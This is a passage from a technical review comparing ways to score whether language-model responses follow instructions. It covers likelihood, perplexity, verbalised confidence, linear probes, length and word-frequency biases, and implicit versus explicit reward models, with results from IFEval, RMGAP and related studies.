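To remove these influences, Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 write a controlled set of responses. For each prompt they wanted a compliant response, a clear violation and a subtle violation, all of similar length. They kept only responses that GPT-4 rated above 8 out of 9 for task quality, and gave the same responses to all four models. The final set contains 429 compliant responses, 411 clear violations and 381 subtle ones.

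The task in one prompt is to write a short résumé for a refinery operator with five years of experience, using the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". The compliant response includes the phrase "collaborated with friends at Hanson Chemicals". The clear violation contains neither keyword. The subtle violation includes "Hanson" but uses "colleagues" instead of "friends". The checking program marks both violations as failures.

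A second set, called Realistic, keeps the natural differences in length and contains 369 compliant responses and 345 violations written by five models, again filtered for quality. The table shows the range across the four scoring models of each model's average AUROC over rule types. The linear probe in the last row is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, which the researchers trained to predict the program's labels.

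| Score | Realistic | Controlled, clear violations | Controlled, subtle violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.61–0.63 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.42–0.52 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.46–0.51 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 |
| Verdict probability | 0.47–0.51 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.44–0.48 |
| Normalised verdict probability | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 |
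| Verbalised confidence | 0.48–0.53 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Linear probe | 0.61–0.72 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 |

With this many responses, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly 0.02. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table therefore mean little, but the drop in AUROC for sequence probability is much larger. Among the six scores that need no training, sequence probability was the best for every model on natural responses, where violations averaged 308 tokens and compliant responses 235. Once the researchers brought the lengths close together, it fell below chance on clear violations for every model, so its earlier advantage came mostly or entirely from length.

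The perplexity results are harder to interpret because the paper does not state whether low or high perplexity counted as a sign of compliance. If low perplexity counted, the AUROC of about 0.6 suggests that compliant responses in the controlled set were more probable per token. They were also still slightly shorter on average, at 216 tokens against 236 for clear violations, so their total probability should usually have been higher too, but sequence probability ranked them lower. If high perplexity counted, the two results would agree, and compliant responses would be slightly less probable both per token and in total. The résumé shows how this could happen, because "colleagues" is a more ordinary word than "friends" in that sentence. Under either reading, the AUROC for perplexity stays within 0.12 of chance in every condition.

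Asking the model worked better than using likelihood on clear violations. Verbalised confidence was the best of the six scores for both Llama models and Mistral, with a high of 0.71 for Mistral. For Phi-3-mini, the normalised verdict probability was best, at 0.72. Normalising it raised the score from 0.56 to 0.72 for Phi-3-mini and from 0.48 to 0.66 for Mistral. Phi-3-mini and Mistral each beat the larger Llama model on their best measure, so model size did not determine the ranking.

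Most of this advantage disappeared on subtle violations. Verbalised confidence fell to 0.56 or lower, and the probe to 0.58 or lower. The highest figure was 0.62, for Phi-3-mini's normalised verdict, which means the score would rank a violation above a compliant response in 38% of random pairs. A developer could not rely on any of these measures to catch a response with one missing keyword, or with eight placeholders where the rule required ten.

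In the controlled set, each model also scored text written by GPT-4, whereas on IFEval it scored its own. The low scores on subtle violations show that these models could not reliably judge a finished response, but they do not establish how well a model could detect subtle violations in its own writing, where the token probabilities follow a different pattern.

### The rule against commas

Results on one IFEval rule show that following a rule and recognising a violation are separate abilities. Heo and colleagues describe the rule as a ban on punctuation, but IFEval's only punctuation rule forbids commas. The four models followed it 10% to 24% of the time, far below their overall success rates. Even so, verbalised confidence distinguished compliant responses from clear violations with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.73.

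Heo and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty complying because almost all their training text contains normal punctuation. To follow the rule, a model must avoid a comma everywhere one would be natural, and a longer response has more such places. The smaller Llama model's compliant responses averaged 49 tokens, while its violations averaged 246. Judging a finished response is easier in principle, since a single comma shows that it broke the rule.

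But there is little evidence that models detect this violation unusually well. For each model, the AUROC was only 0.01 or 0.02 above that model's average across all rules. The controlled set had just 40 compliant responses and 56 clear violations for this rule, which gives a standard error of about 0.06. The probe did worse than usual on this rule, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.67 depending on the model and layer. The results support only the conclusion that the models usually broke this rule and that detection was about average.

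The study's figures for individual rules may also be unreliable. Sequence probability should separate the two groups well, because their lengths are 49 and 246 tokens. Yet the study reports an AUROC of 0.57 for sequence probability on this rule in IFEval, close to the figures for most other rules.

### What a probe detects

The probe had the highest AUROC on clear violations for all four models. Heo and colleagues take its lead over verbalised confidence and verdicts as a sign that internal activations contain information about compliance that is missing from the models' answers. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers trained only the probe on labelled examples. They used 70% of the responses for training and the other 30% for testing, which left very few examples of some rules. The full Realistic set, for instance, contained only 12 responses involving rules about language,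 and the AUROCs for those rules ranged from 0.33 to 1.00.

In a companion study, *Do LLMs Know Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict compliance from the prompt, before the model writes anything. They looked for a direction (a particular combination of activations) in the model's internal representation of the prompt that separates successes from failures. The direction they found worked on new tasks but not on new types of rule, so a probe trained on keyword and length rules would be of little use for a rule about tone. Shifting the representation along this direction made models follow instructions more often than random shifts did, without reducing response quality.

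In further analysis, the direction was more closely related to how the prompt was phrased than to the difficulty of the task or the rule. It therefore partly predicts whether the model responds well to a particular wording. That could help a developer choose between two phrasings of a rule, but it is different from checking whether a finished response complied. Phrasing alone cannot explain the probe's success on the controlled set, because the compliant and violating responses there were to largely the same prompts.

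Later work supports the view that a probe with enough labels can extract more than a direct question does. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a large collection of synthetic responses to IFEval-style rules. When asked whether a response met a rule, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 56.1% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on compliant responses and the accuracy on violations. Guessing gives 50%. About 10% of the model's replies were unusable, often because it carried out the instruction instead of judging the response. Linear probes on the same model reached 83.5%.

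This result came from separate probes for 15 rule types, each with at least 100 training examples. The researchers left out the ten rarer types. Training the whole model on the labels raised balanced accuracy to about 95%, so the probes missed some of what the model could learn about these rules. Both methods need labelled examples, unlike the token-probability scores.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found that asking a model which of five ingredients it would avoid across a range of dishes predicted its choices better than a probe of its internal activations. The model's own answers about which ingredients it would use were right 87.8% of the time, and the best probe was right 83.8% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. These questions concern the model's general habits, which may be easier to report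 than whether a particular response contains an error. The result still counts against a general rule that internal activations are more informative than a model's answers.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison by Heo and colleagues on models from 2025 or 2026, though two studies cover parts of it.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 prompts per model, half of which the model had followed. Verbalised confidence had AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.518, and perplexity had AUROCs of 0.497 and 0.529. A linear probe trained on 400 other prompts reached 0.757 and 0.759. These results resemble the earlier ones, but all three methods predicted success before the model wrote its response. Perplexity was calculated on the prompt, so the test doesn't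 show whether the likelihood of a response indicates that it followed the instructions.

The same study showed how much success can depend on small changes to a prompt. The researchers wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt by rephrasing it, adding a compatible extra requirement, or changing a detail such as the required word count. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it followed both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of them. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%.

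Pitis and colleagues scored finished responses using the normalised verdict probability of Qwen3 models with no extra training, and measured how well it matched the checking program on IFEval-style rules. The AUROC was 0.458 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.554 for the one with 4 billion. The larger model did much better on some other tasks, including judging whether a contract contained a particular provision (AUROC 0.821), so its weakness on IFEval-style rules was not a general inability to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. Many of these rules depend on exact counts or formatting, which may explain the difficulty.

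Training the 4-billion-parameter model on a broad set of other yes-or-no criteria, with no examples from the benchmark, raised its AUROC on these rules to 0.704. LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter model built for grading responses, reached 0.751.

Neither study tested a rule-conditioned ratio or an implicit reward, and neither did Heo and colleagues. Their results apply only to likelihoods and verdicts. They also don't show how well the strongest current models would do, because they examined the probabilities of small models only.

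Repeating the original test on a leading model would be difficult even with access to its token probabilities. At GPT-5's success rate, the 541 IFEval prompts would yield only about 22 failures, and an AUROC based on so few would have a standard error of about 0.06. A new test would need harder rules. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 such rules. They found that most models had overfitted to the small set of rules in existing benchmarks and did much worse on unfamiliar ones. IFBench would therefore produce more failures, and its programs would still label responses without relying on another model's judgment.

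## Length, word frequency and wording

When Heo and colleagues had models score responses of similar length, the log-likelihood lost the small advantage it had shown on natural responses. Word frequency and the choice among equivalent phrasings also affect likelihood, whether or not a response follows the rule. Researchers have corrections for length, word frequency and phrasing, but each relies on an assumption that is false for some rules.

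### Why longer responses score lower

No logprob is above 0, so each additional token lowers the response's total log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, give this as a reason not to treat the probability of a long response as confidence in its answer. Most tokens in a long response serve grammar or flow, and they lower the total even when they have little effect on the answer.

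Dividing each response's log-likelihood by its number of tokens can reverse a ranking. Suppose one response has 40 tokens and a log-likelihood of −24, and another has 80 tokens and a log-likelihood of −40. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher average per token, at −0.50 compared with −0.60. Neither calculation measures whether a response followed the rule.

In practice, averaging often works better than summing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) suggests one reason. Tokenizers usually split text into pieces of roughly equal frequency, so a text's token count roughly tracks how improbable the text is out of context. Dividing by the count may therefore correct for some of that improbability as well as for length.

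The unit of length also matters. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models on multiple-choice tests, found that on two benchmarks, dividing by characters often ranked answers better than dividing by tokens. Dividing by tokens was often better for models trained to output the label of the correct answer.

### What averaging breaks

Averaging a response's token logprobs favours predictable text. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that after about the 20th token of a response, the average logprob rose by roughly 0.15 for every ten tokens, which gives longer responses an advantage. Stock openings such as "To solve this problem" also scored high. *LBR* (2026), a study of systems that recommend items by the likelihood of their titles, argues that averaging fails because it treats all tokens as equally informative.

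Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, traced a similar bias to individual tokens. They collected 20 worked solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems and used a small model to select the five most natural solutions to each problem by each of four measures. All four measures favoured solutions with longer reasoning steps. In one example, an eight-token step beginning "But again" had an average log probability of −2.15 per token, while a 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41. The first token was improbable in both steps, at −6.69 and −5.48, because a new step can go in many directions. It lowered the longer step's average less because that average covered more tokens.

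Averaging also dilutes the effect of a forbidden comma, and filler can more than offset what remains. Suppose a 300-token response follows the rule and has an average logprob of −0.600. Adding a comma with a logprob of −4.6 and ten filler tokens with logprobs of −0.05 each raises the average to −0.595, so the response that breaks the rule scores higher than the original.

Going back to the sum doesn't help, because sums and averages rank responses of equal length in the same order. The comma is hard to detect mainly because the logprobs of the other 300 tokens vary so much. Suppose token logprobs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sum over 300 tokens then has a standard deviation of about 17, and a violation that lowers the sum by 4.6 would give an AUROC of only about 0.57. For ten-token responses, the standard deviation is about 3 and the AUROC would be about 0.85.

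Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the violating token is improbable, which isn't true when the model wrote the response by greedy decoding. If the violation is a missing keyword, there is no single violating token.

### Common words and unusual outputs

Rare words lower a response's likelihood even when they are correct. White and Arase (2026) measured this in *FreqBLiMP* with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". They generated three sets of 67,000 pairs, using common, rare and very rare words. The typical noun, verb or adjective in the rarest set was about 160 times less frequent than the typical one in the common set.

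For the grammatical sentences, the average logprob per word fell by 2.58 from the most frequent words to the least frequent, a roughly 13-fold drop in probability per word. Yet the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence was more probable fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The rare words lowered the likelihood of both sentences in a pair, so most of the effect cancelled in the comparison.

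The largest losses came in pairs that required knowledge of particular words, such as which verbs can be passive. Pairs that tested agreement between words, like the example about the book, had small losses. Pairs that share almost all their words can test a rule about punctuation. But for a rule such as "use plain English", matching word frequency would remove much of the difference the rule requires.

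The bias toward common text also affects what models write. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks with one correct answer and varied only how probable that answer was as English text, which should not matter for such tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 accuracy, probable output | GPT-4 accuracy, improbable output |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
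| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |

The researchers also changed one word in each probable sentence to an unlikely one, encoded the result and asked GPT-4 to decode it. GPT-4 gave the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one. For example, in a sentence about building a bridge, it decoded "of their owl" as "of their own".

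Language models tend to assign higher probability to common text. With a rule such as "use no commas", this can make violations more likely and lower the scores of responses that comply.

Training a model to reason reduced this effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated four of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

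No one appears to have published the same tests on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026, which are much more capable and may make few errors on such tasks. Even if they do make fewer errors, their likelihood scores could still be biased, because a model can write an unusual answer correctly while giving its wording a low probability.

Explicit reward models can have a similar bias. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single words as answers to questions about the best and the worst thing. More frequent words tended to score higher in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". The study suggests that the bias may come from the language models underlying the reward models.

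### Equivalent wordings

Holtzman and colleagues call it surface form competition when different wordings of the same answer divide its probability. In their example, a model has to choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can get more because it is a more common word.

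A small change of wording can greatly change the probability a model gives an answer. When the researchers asked GPT-3 why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second answer roughly 55 times less probable. When they put each explanation first and scored the statement that the bar closed, its log-likelihood was about −12 both times.

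*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason for a language model to give paraphrases similar probabilities, because they carry different amounts of information. This is a fair defence of likelihood as a description of text, but it doesn't help someone using likelihood to measure compliance, since both answers about the bar comply equally with most rules.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from unlisted strings can't change a model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap in probability between the top two options. Short multiple-choice answers can meet this condition, but a response of several hundred tokens almost never can, because nearly all the probability belongs to other strings.

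Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent wordings would solve the problem in principle. But Wagner and Abend point out that it is unclear which wordings a string like "probably heads" should be grouped with, and that a longer text may describe many events at once.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, instead generate up to five paraphrases of each answer option and use the highest score among the original and its paraphrases. Doing this only for the correct answers raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of school science questions by about 8 percentage points, while doing it only for the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. Part of both changes is mechanical, because this method can raise an option's score but can't lower it.

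Their stronger evidence comes from comparing two models trained on the same material, one in English and the other in a Spanish translation. When the models wrote their own answers, they were almost equally accurate, at 33.1% and 33.2%. When the researchers scored fixed answers by likelihood, the English model led by 5.3 points. Dividing the scores by the number of tokens widened the gap to 8.0 points. Using the best paraphrase of each option reduced the gaps on multiple-choice tests to below 1 point.

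### Subtracting a baseline likelihood

Another correction subtracts how probable the answer would be without the specific question. Holtzman and colleagues score the explanation of why the bar closed like this:

log P(explanation | "The bar closed because") − log P(explanation | "because")

The second term measures how common the explanation is as a reason for anything. This score was best or tied for best on 62.5% of 16 multiple-choice test sets with the largest GPT-3 model and on about 87% with the smallest.

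The researchers attribute the gain to removing surface form competition. To test this, they reversed cause and effect in one dataset so that every option was scored on the same final text. They report that plain likelihood then did about as well as the corrected score had done on the original dataset. But in their figures, plain likelihood improved on its own original results for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and got worse for three, including the largest.

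Subtraction fails when the baseline itself helps identify the right answer. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange enough to be improbable with or without the context, so subtraction removes evidence against them. With the largest GPT-3 model, selecting the ending with the highest average log-likelihood was correct 77.2% of the time, but using the subtracted score was correct only 53.5% of the time. In the comparison of English and Spanish models, subtraction narrowed the gap only from 5.3 points to 4.4.

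The rule-conditioned ratio applies the same idea, with the request minus the rule as its baseline. Suppose a response y is one wording of a message m. The ratio then splits into two parts:

log [ P(y | x, R) / P(y | x) ] = log [ P(m | x, R) / P(m | x) ] + log [ P(y | m, x, R) / P(y | m, x) ]

The first part measures how the rule changes the probability of the message, and the second measures how it changes the choice of wording. If the rule doesn't affect wording, the second part is zero and every paraphrase of the message gets the same ratio, so the effects of surface form competition and word frequency cancel. These effects need not cancel for a rule that changes the wording, such as "write formally".

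Length doesn't cancel in the same way. In the table's invented example, three responses comply equally well and the rule raises the logprob of every token by 0.05.

| Response | Log-likelihood with the rule | Without the rule | Ratio | Ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, common words | −24 | −26 | +2 | 0.05 |
| 40 tokens, rare words | −44 | −46 | +2 | 0.05 |
| 160 tokens, common words | −96 | −104 | +8 | 0.05 |

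The ratio removes the penalty for rare words, but small differences in token logprobs between the prompts add up over a longer response. Dividing by length corrects this in the example only because the rule's effect is spread evenly across tokens. If the rule raised the logprob of one decisive token by 2 and did not change the others, both the 40-token and the 160-token response would have a ratio of +2. Dividing by length would then wrongly give the longer response a quarter of the shorter one's score.

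### Length in preference training

The implicit reward is also a sum of differences over tokens, and the preferred answers in preference data are often slightly longer on average than the rejected ones. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that preferred answers in a dialogue dataset averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO training on this dataset and on a set of summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers that averaged about twice the length of those in the data.

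Park and colleagues added a penalty for each token to the training objective. When two answers are compared, the resulting loss adds a larger length term to the longer one's score, so training doesn't have to raise its log-ratio as much. With the penalty, the model's answers stayed much closer in length to those it wrote before DPO. Among models whose answers had similar average lengths, those trained with the penalty had win rates up to about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on overall preference, not on compliance with a rule.

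A model may give shorter answers and still have a score that depends on length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on the trained models' own responses, in 11 of the 12 settings that used Park and colleagues' length penalty. For standard DPO, length and implicit reward were only weakly correlated on preference data like that used in training, so checking only such data would miss most of the problem.

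Other methods change how training uses token likelihoods. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies the likelihoods in DPO and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, uses the per-token log-likelihood as its reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as a direct remedy for length bias.

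*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) tested that remedy. SimPO produced shorter answers than DPO, but its implicit reward rose just as steeply with length. The researchers calculated this reward as the usual summed log-ratio for both methods, so the result doesn't show whether SimPO's own per-token reward depends on length.

Two other methods in the same study showed a much weaker trend, even though the researchers calculated the same summed ratio for them. Both learned from the numerical scores of a reward model trained to resist length bias, while DPO and SimPO learned only which of two answers that model had scored higher. So summing doesn't always lead to length bias, and the training signal also matters. The researchers suspect that reducing the scores to preferences removed the protection against length bias.

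Some developers still divide the log-ratio by length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report from November, describes a model trained with DPO on the mean log-ratio per token, on the grounds that a summed margin partly reflects length instead of quality. Taking the mean stops the reward from growing just because an answer has more tokens, but it can't correct labels that favour long answers.

### Scoring only the relevant tokens

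If most tokens add only noise, a researcher can try to leave them out. Wang and colleagues dropped the first token of each reasoning step before averaging. Models trained on the solutions chosen this way were on average 6.28 percentage points more accurate than models trained on solutions chosen by the best earlier method. When they instead kept those tokens and used a regression to adjust for their share of the text, the gain rose to 9.08 points. Both corrections require knowing in advance which tokens distort the average.

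Li and colleagues select tokens automatically. They trace back from the final answer through the reasoning using the model's attention weights, which measure how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. They keep at most ten tokens and estimate confidence from those. This method finds tokens that influenced the answer, but those may not be the ones that determine whether the answer followed a rule.

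The relevant tokens are easy to find for a rule like "use no commas", but a program that can find commas can already check whether the response followed the rule. For "do not flatter the user", the evidence may be spread over a whole paragraph, and selecting it requires the same judgment that the score was supposed to replace.

### Comparing responses of equal length

Researchers can also compare only responses of similar length. This assumes that length has no legitimate connection with compliance, which is false for a rule such as "answer in under 50 words". Matching by length can also mislead for other rules. The smaller Llama model's comma-free responses were much shorter than its responses with commas, so pairs matched for length would consist largely of unusual responses.

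Fitting a curve of score against length and subtracting it would keep all the responses. But *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that this correction also assumes that the true reward is independent of length.

The closest match is a pair of responses that differ only in the violation, like the sentence pairs in *FreqBLiMP*. Such pairs hold length, vocabulary and wording nearly constant, so they are well suited to testing a score. They are less useful for checking a single response, because a developer would have to know where the violation was to create the compliant version.

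## Implicit rewards compared with trained reward models

An explicit reward model usually picks the preferred response more often than an implicit reward trained on the same preferences. The implicit reward depends more on the exact words of the training responses, so it can misjudge a response that makes the same point in different words. The gap varies with the data, and the implicit reward does better on some mathematics and coding tests.

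### How the comparison works

Researchers score the same labelled pairs of responses with an implicit reward and with an explicit reward model, then compare the two on pairwise accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

An explicit reward model is a language model with a new output layer, which the implicit reward doesn't need. The model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation. The new layer, called a linear head, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to give one score.

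Researchers can train both on the same pairs with the same loss:

loss = −log σ( reward of preferred response − reward of rejected response )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference between the two rewards, called the margin, into a probability. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while a margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. In the fairest comparisons, the implicit and trained reward models start from the same language model, so they differ mainly in how they calculate the reward.

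Most of these tests use labels for general preference, so high accuracy is evidence about rule-following only when the prompt determines which response is better.

### The first comparisons

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR). They trained explicit reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries that people had compared. These models chose the preferred summary in 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs, respectively. They then trained DPO models on the same pairs in the same order, and the DPO models' implicit rewards were less accurate at all three sizes.

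They suggest that an explicit model can change its reward substantially by adjusting the linear head, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. They also point out that the DPO loss contains the constant β and the explicit model's loss doesn't. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gap depends on how closely the test data resemble the training data. They trained three models on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on new pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the same dataset, the two methods were about equal, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was ahead in over 90%, by about 3 percentage points on average.

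Higher accuracy on the training dataset did not guarantee higher accuracy on other datasets. When the researchers trained Gemma-7B on dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, the implicit reward was right on 75.3% of new pairs from that dataset, compared with 71.7% for the explicit model. On the other datasets, the implicit reward was right on 66.3% of pairs and the explicit model on 68.3%.

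These datasets differ in many ways, so Lin and colleagues also ran two controlled tests with Gemma-2B. In one, they kept the summarisation task but replaced Reddit posts with news articles. In the other, they kept the prompts but had a different model write the responses. The implicit reward was less accurate in both.

### Rankings by likelihood alone

A trained model's likelihood and its implicit reward can rank the same pair of responses differently. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-likelihood of −50 and the rejected one −40, and training changes these to −48 and −42. The preferred response gained 2 and the rejected one lost 2, so the implicit reward ranks them correctly, but the rejected response is still more probable under the trained model.

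*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often trained models give the preferred response the higher likelihood. Most of the models tested did so in fewer than 60% of pairs on common preference datasets. On one validation set, four open models did so in 40% to 42% of pairs when the logprobs were summed, and 53% or 54% when they were averaged. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which helps explain why the sums did worse than guessing.

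In principle, training could do much better. If a fraction α of raters prefers one response, the model that maximises the training objective satisfies:

P*(preferred) / P*(rejected) = [ P_ref(preferred) / P_ref(rejected) ] × [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β)

With β at 0.1 and 60% of raters in favour, the last factor is about 58, which adds 4.1 to the difference in log-likelihood. That would not close the gap of 10 in the example. With 90% in favour, the formula would add 22, which would close it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculated that ideal versions of the four models would rank most pairs correctly, but the actual models' accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower.

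They then tracked the rankings during DPO training. When held-out loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

The researchers show why the loss can fall without correcting a ranking. If the reference model's log-likelihood is higher by c for the rejected response, the ranking changes only when the loss for that pair falls to −log σ(βc). If β is 0.1 and c is 10, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.31. If c is 50, which is plausible for long responses, the loss must fall below 0.007.

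These results are evidence against judging responses by a trained model's likelihood, even on the preferences it learned from. We can infer little from them about the implicit reward, which subtracts the reference model's likelihood and so removes that model's initial errors.

### A benchmark where the prompt decides

The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) comes closer to testing compliance, because the right response changes with the prompt. It starts from questions about everyday conversation, writing, reasoning and safety. For each question, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a separate prompt for each response, describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four.

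In one set of responses defining armed robbery, a terse, formal definition is right for someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation is right for someone running a safety workshop for teenagers. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets and measures both pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the score ranks the right response above the other three.

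A score that does not depend on the prompt performs at chance in this design because it always ranks the four responses in the same order. Each response is compared with the other three when it is the right one. The first-ranked response wins all three comparisons, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none, for a total of 6 of 12, or 50%. The first-ranked response is right for one prompt in four, so the score picks the right response 25% of the time. A preference for long responses or common words therefore cannot raise either figure above chance by itself.

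| Model and score | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any score that ignores the prompt | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, implicit reward after DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, explicit reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, explicit reward model | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, weighted log-likelihood | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probability of "YES" | 66.8% | 43.8% |

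The two Tulu models share the same underlying language model, so they give the closest comparison. The explicit reward model leads by 7.3 points on pairs and 8.2 on best-of-N. Skywork's additional lead may come from its training data. But another explicit reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, did no better than guessing, with accuracies of 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on best-of-N.

The weighted log-likelihood comes from a different model, so its lead over Tulu's implicit reward doesn't show that likelihood is the better score. The weighted log-likelihood also depends mostly on how a response begins. Each token has 0.93 times the weight of the one before, so in a long response the first ten tokens carry about half the total weight and the first fifty about 97%. This weighting largely avoids the penalty for length, but a violation in the third paragraph would barely affect the score.

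Zhou and Li also rephrased each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed the same. The implicit rewards of the study's two DPO models gave identical rankings for all three phrasings 56% to 59% of the time, similar to the best explicit reward models. However, a score that depended little on the prompt would also be stable when the prompt was reworded.

### Why implicit rewards follow particular words

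Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived how a single small training update on one pair of responses changes the reward of a different response. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer changes.

For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to:

h(new) · h(preferred) − h(new) · h(rejected)

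Here h is the hidden representation of the prompt and response, and the dot product is larger when two representations point in similar directions. The new response gains reward if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Its tokens affect the reward only through that representation. Language models often represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so what the model learned from one wording can carry over to another.

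For an implicit reward, the update compares every token in the new response with every token in the two training responses. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the text before the two tokens by a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − P(new token in the training context) − P(training token in the new context) + overlap

The overlap is the sum over the vocabulary of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. The update adds the terms for the preferred response and subtracts those for the rejected one.

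Suppose the answer is a single word, and the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each and "no" and "nope" 0.1 each. The model is then trained on a pair in which "yes" is preferred to "no". If the contexts are identical, the overlap is 0.34. The coefficient for "sure" is −0.46 against the preferred answer and −0.16 against the rejected one, so the net change is −0.30.

| Answer | Net coefficient |
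|---|---|
| "yes" | +0.70 |
| "sure" | −0.30 |
| "nope" | −0.30 |
| "no" | −1.30 |

"Sure" loses reward even though it means the same as "yes", because the probabilities must add up to 1 and making "yes" more probable takes probability from the alternatives. The reward for "nope" falls by exactly the same amount, so training hasn't taught the model which of the two is better.

Razin and colleagues prove that this tie is permanent under certain conditions:

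- the hidden representations stay fixed;
- every training response is a single token;
- both kinds of reward model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly;
- the learning rate is small enough;
- the test responses are single tokens that never appeared as training responses.

The implicit reward then has an accuracy of exactly 50% on the test pairs, however long training lasts, because the final layer has separate weights for each token and training on "yes" and "no" never changes the weights for "sure" and "nope". The explicit reward model can do better. It eventually ranks correctly every test pair that would be ranked correctly by the direction that separates preferred from rejected representations in the training data by the widest margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee the explicit model any accuracy if the representations don't reflect the relevant difference.

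Real responses have many tokens and share most of them, and ordinary training also changes the hidden representations. The researchers therefore tested the prediction while training all parameters. For prompts asking a model whether it agrees with a statement, they wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree. One preferred answer was "In my view, the answer is yes", and one rejected answer was "My judgement: no". After training, they tested the models on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

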